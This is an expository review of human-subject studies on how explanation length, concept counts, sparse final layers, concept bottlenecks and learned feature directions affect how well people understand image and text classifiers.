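Some additions to an explanation take much longer to process than others, a difference that counting features misses. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured this with rules about which meals or medicines to give to imaginary aliens, about whom nobody has prior knowledge. A typical rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check whether one was correct, or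 to say whether changing one fact would change that answer. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 367 in total who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long breaks.

These are the estimated effects on the time taken to answer a question correctly:

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
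| One more concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |
| One more repetition of each input | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

A "concept" here is a combination of inputs that recurs in the rules. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effects of concepts were significant in both settings, and those of repetition in neither. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of lines and items were significant only for medicines. (The paper's text names the meals instead, but its p-values point to the medicines.)

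Surprisingly, named definitions made more work for readers instead of saving it. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. People had to look up each name before they could use the rule that contained it.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. The experiment also excluded people who couldn't do the practice questions. It therefore shows what slows down competent readers, but not when readers stop understanding.

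A circuit with 12 labelled latents requires the reader to learn up to 12 definitions, which add more difficulty than other kinds of length. The difficulty may be smaller when the labels are familiar words such as "fur", and greater when a latent needs a label such as "punctuation just before a surprise".

### How many concepts people will accept

Image classifiers allow a more realistic test of explanation length. One way to explain such a classifier is to approximate each of its scores as a weighted sum of the objects, or concepts, in the picture. For "bedroom", the sum might include +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and 34 smaller terms. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues divided 125 online participants into four groups (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022). Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts appeared in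 each of ten images, and the interface used their answers to compute scores for four possible scenes. The fourth group saw no concepts and judged the scene from ten example images of each.

| Explanation | Time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
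| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

("Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts present in the image that people marked as present. For the concept groups, the last column uses the scene with the highest computed score.)

People given more concepts spent more time in total but less on each one, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight. They also missed more of the concepts. People predicted the model about equally well with any number of concepts, and hardly better than people who had only examples. Standard deviations were 22 to 30 points and each group had about 30 people, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

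The researchers used only images for which marking the concepts correctly would give the model's answer. Someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%, so the errors came from failing to recognise concepts. Shortening the list to eight concepts improved recognition but did not noticeably improve the predictions.

After seeing that longer explanations matched the model more often, participants also chose the length they preferred. Sixteen concepts got 33% of the votes, 8 got 28%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves about 12% for the shortest option, 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. This limit reflects people's preferences and how well they recognise concepts, since they predicted the model about equally well with 8 concepts and with 32. People who debug models professionally might accept more concepts.

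A short list of familiar words can still be a bad explanation. The explanation of how one classifier recognized a hockey arena used "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" when the concept labels came from one set of images, but only "plaything" and "road" when they came from another. The concepts were also often harder for a network to detect than the scenes they were supposed to explain. A bathroom, for example, was easier to detect than a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub or screen door. The classifier therefore probably doesn't recognize a bathroom by first finding these objects, even if that explanation sounds natural to a reader.

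### Classifiers with a sparse final layer

The explanations in that experiment were approximations added afterwards. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) instead simplified the classifier's own final decision. A network's last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features, which has 2,048 terms in an ordinary image classifier. They kept a trained network's features and replaced only this layer with one that uses fewer features for each class.

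They fitted the new layer with a penalty called the *elastic net*. For a single output y, with weights β on the features X, training minimises

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[(1 − α)·½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁]

N is the number of examples, β₀ is a constant, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts. The L1 part pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. The squared part favours spreading weight across features that are nearly duplicates. Suppose two identical features need a total weight of 1. The L1 part is 1 however the weight is divided, but the sum of squares is 1 if one feature has all of it and ½ if it is split equally. The elastic net therefore tends to keep both features, which makes the list slightly longer but avoids an arbitrary choice between them.

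The procedure starts with λ high enough to make every weight zero, then lowers it step by step, producing increasingly dense layers. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, this left 20 to 30 features per class and reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Listing only the largest weights of a dense layer would be easier than fitting a new one, but it can be very misleading. These are the accuracies when each layer could use only its top features, or everything except them:

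| Task and layer | All features | Top features only | Without the top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense (top 10) | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse (top 10) | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, dense (top 5) | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse (top 5) | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The reviews are either positive or negative, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. With only the dense layer's five most important features, the classifier did little better than guessing, and removing those five barely reduced its accuracy. A reader who studied them would have learned almost nothing about how the classifier works.

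In a test of human understanding, online workers saw five features that a layer used for some class, with their weights but without the class's name, and picked which of three images the model would rate most typical of the class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, each with a margin of error of about three points. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

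This is a large effect, probably mainly because the sparse explanation showed readers a larger part of what the model does. Everyone saw five features, so the sparse explanation was no quicker to read, but five is perhaps a quarter of everything that goes into the sparse layer's decision and only about 0.2% of what goes into the dense layer's.

The features used by the sparse layer may also have clearer meanings. In another test, workers looked at images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, and said whether the images shared a visible pattern. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for features used by the sparse layer. Both layers use the same network, so the penalty can only have changed which features the classifier uses, not the features themselves.

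A sparse layer also made some mistakes easy to trace. For over 30% of its wrong answers on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the error. Workers who saw an illustration of that feature said it was present in the misclassified image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. The researchers had already found the mistake and the feature responsible, so the workers only had to recognise the feature. That may be why this result looks more encouraging than the apartment experiments, where people overlooked mistakes. The experiment also didn't compare the sparse layer with the dense one.

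Some findings about sparse models also held for the original dense models. The features of one sparse classifier for toxic comments suggested that it treated words for religious and other groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences flipped the sparse classifier's answer in 74.4% of cases and the original dense classifier's in 62.2%.

### A cap on concepts per class

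Wong and colleagues made each decision depend on fewer features but left the features themselves unchanged. A *concept bottleneck model* is meant to make the features understandable too, by adding a layer in which each unit is assigned a named concept such as "red beak". A linear final layer then computes the classes from these concepts alone. The decision should then be understandable, but only if each unit responds to the concept it is named after.

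High accuracy doesn't show that a network's concepts mean what their names say. For example, a network might have two features, z₁ and z₂, where the correct class depends only on z₁. If someone adds two concepts with arbitrary names, "wings" = z₁ + z₂ and "beak" = z₁ − z₂, the final layer can recover z₁ exactly as half of "wings" plus half of "beak". The classifier then works perfectly, but its explanation in terms of wings and beaks is meaningless.

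Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that this happens in general. Let a concept layer compute k random weighted sums of d features. The expected squared error in imitating any linear classifier with weights w on the original features is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

when k is below d, and zero when k is at least d. (λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most.) With enough concepts, the final layer can undo the random mixing.

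Their remedy is to limit the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

In the example with wings and beaks, a cap of one concept per class would prevent the final layer from recovering z₁, because neither concept alone gives it. A cap per class is much looser than a cap on the whole layer. With 200 bird species and an NEC of 5, the final layer has 1,000 nonzero weights, and different species can use entirely different concepts.

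Srivastava and colleagues compared several models at an NEC of 5, which they chose so that a person could easily check every concept behind a decision. Their own model, VLG-CBM, asks a language model for visual concepts and uses an object detector to find out which are present in each training image. It then fits the final layer with the elastic net. LF-CBM also has a sparse final layer but no object detector. LM4CV instead restricts the total number of concepts and connects all of them to every class, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts altogether. These are the accuracies with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions:

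| Dataset | Random concepts | LM4CV | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 67.6% | 53.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 29.5% | 14.6% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 25.4% | 3.6% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 18.0% | 3.8% | 52.9% | 59.7% |

Five concepts in total were almost useless for telling 1,000 classes apart, and did worse than five per class taken from a large set of random concepts. Five well-chosen concepts per class gave nearly 60% accuracy. Raising the cap on concepts per class helped only a little, and VLG-CBM averaged 62.7% over caps from 5 to 30. A reader who wants short explanations is therefore much better off with a wide layer and few connections per class than with a narrow layer.

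A cap of five doesn't always expose meaningless concepts, though. With features from a different network, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy on the bird species, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM and 53.5% for LF-CBM, which did much worse than the random concepts. Accuracy under a cap is better evidence than accuracy without one, but it can't replace checking whether the concepts fit the images.

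The cap also has to apply when the final layer is fitted. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in existing models, LF-CBM changed its answer on 49% of bird images, LaBo (another concept model) on 81% and LM4CV on 98%. VLG-CBM, which they had fitted with the cap, changed its answer on 0.12%. A list of top concepts can leave out most of what determines a model's answer, as with the dense layers of Wong and colleagues.

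A newer approach takes the concepts from the network itself. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that a language model may suggest concepts that nobody can see in an image, such as "spicy" or "loud", or that a model can't learn from the available data. An earlier model, DN-CBM, had used the latents of a sparse autoencoder fitted to CLIP as its concept layer and named them afterwards. The 2026 paper also starts from learned features, and uses a generalised version of NEC to limit how many contribute to each decision. The dictionary of features is wide, which is meant to make each one clear, while each decision uses only a few of them. Naming the concepts afterwards again raises the problem of whether the names are right.

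### Single neurons against learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether dictionaries provide clearer parts by comparing single neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 392. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that didn't, and then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Each person did 40 trials, all with neurons or all with directions.

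To find the directions, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated a neuron and approximated the whole layer's activations on them as sums of ten non-negative directions. They kept the one that was most often the strongest. It typically combined many neurons, so nothing about it was narrower or shorter than the neuron it replaced. The table gives the share of correct choices, with margins of about 1.5 points:

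| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If all nine contrasting images show monkeys, people can solve the trial by rejecting the new image with a monkey in it, without knowing what the neuron responds to. To address this shortcut, the last two experiments used contrasting images from categories similar to those of the activating images. The advantage of directions on ResNet50 rose from about five points to nine. It was also larger in deeper layers of both networks.

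The two networks looked about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 was 3.6 points ahead when judged by directions. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, which fits the idea that its neurons mix more features.

Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers chose the directions. They divided each neuron's top images into ten patterns and kept the most common one, which should in itself give a more uniform set of images. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested dictionaries fitted to a layer's activations in general. They also found that the directions affected the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the clearer patterns were relevant to those decisions.

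*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reported similar evidence for a small language model, Pythia-70M. Online workers rated its SAE latents as significantly more interpretable than its neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, random latents averaged 52.8, while latents in two circuits that the researchers had extracted averaged 62.3 and 81.5. The latents that matter for a task may therefore be more interpretable than a random sample suggests.

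Ratings like these measure how interpretable a feature seems, and people can be confidently wrong. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) collected answers they could check. They fitted TopK SAEs to six vision models and showed people the images that most activated a latent, with heatmaps of where it was active. Participants then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the latent to be active, or described it in words. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 answers.

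The team had dropped the two-choice task because people can partly solve it without useful information. When they replaced the activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another model, ViT-B/32. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 more interpretable than ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%. But ResNet-50 improved less over these baselines, by 23 points compared with about 27 for ViT-B/32. The baselines for neurons and directions in the 2024 experiments could differ too, although matching the categories should have reduced the problem.

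These are the results of the new tasks:

| Model | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model. DINOv2 might have ranked first in a study based only on ratings.

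All six SAEs had ten latents per model dimension and allowed 38 to be active in each image patch. Click scores still varied by 15 points, so limiting the number of active units doesn't by itself determine how understandable they are. ViT-S is half as wide as ViT-B, with 384 numbers per patch instead of 768, and people located its features less accurately. The two models differ in size as well as width, but this result doesn't support the idea that narrower models are easier to read.

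The best predictor of all three measures of understanding was how concentrated a latent's activity was within the image. Its rank correlation with the click scores was 0.91, though this is a rough estimate from only six models. People seem to need a specific part of the image to look at. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored nearly nine points higher on clicks than DINOv2.
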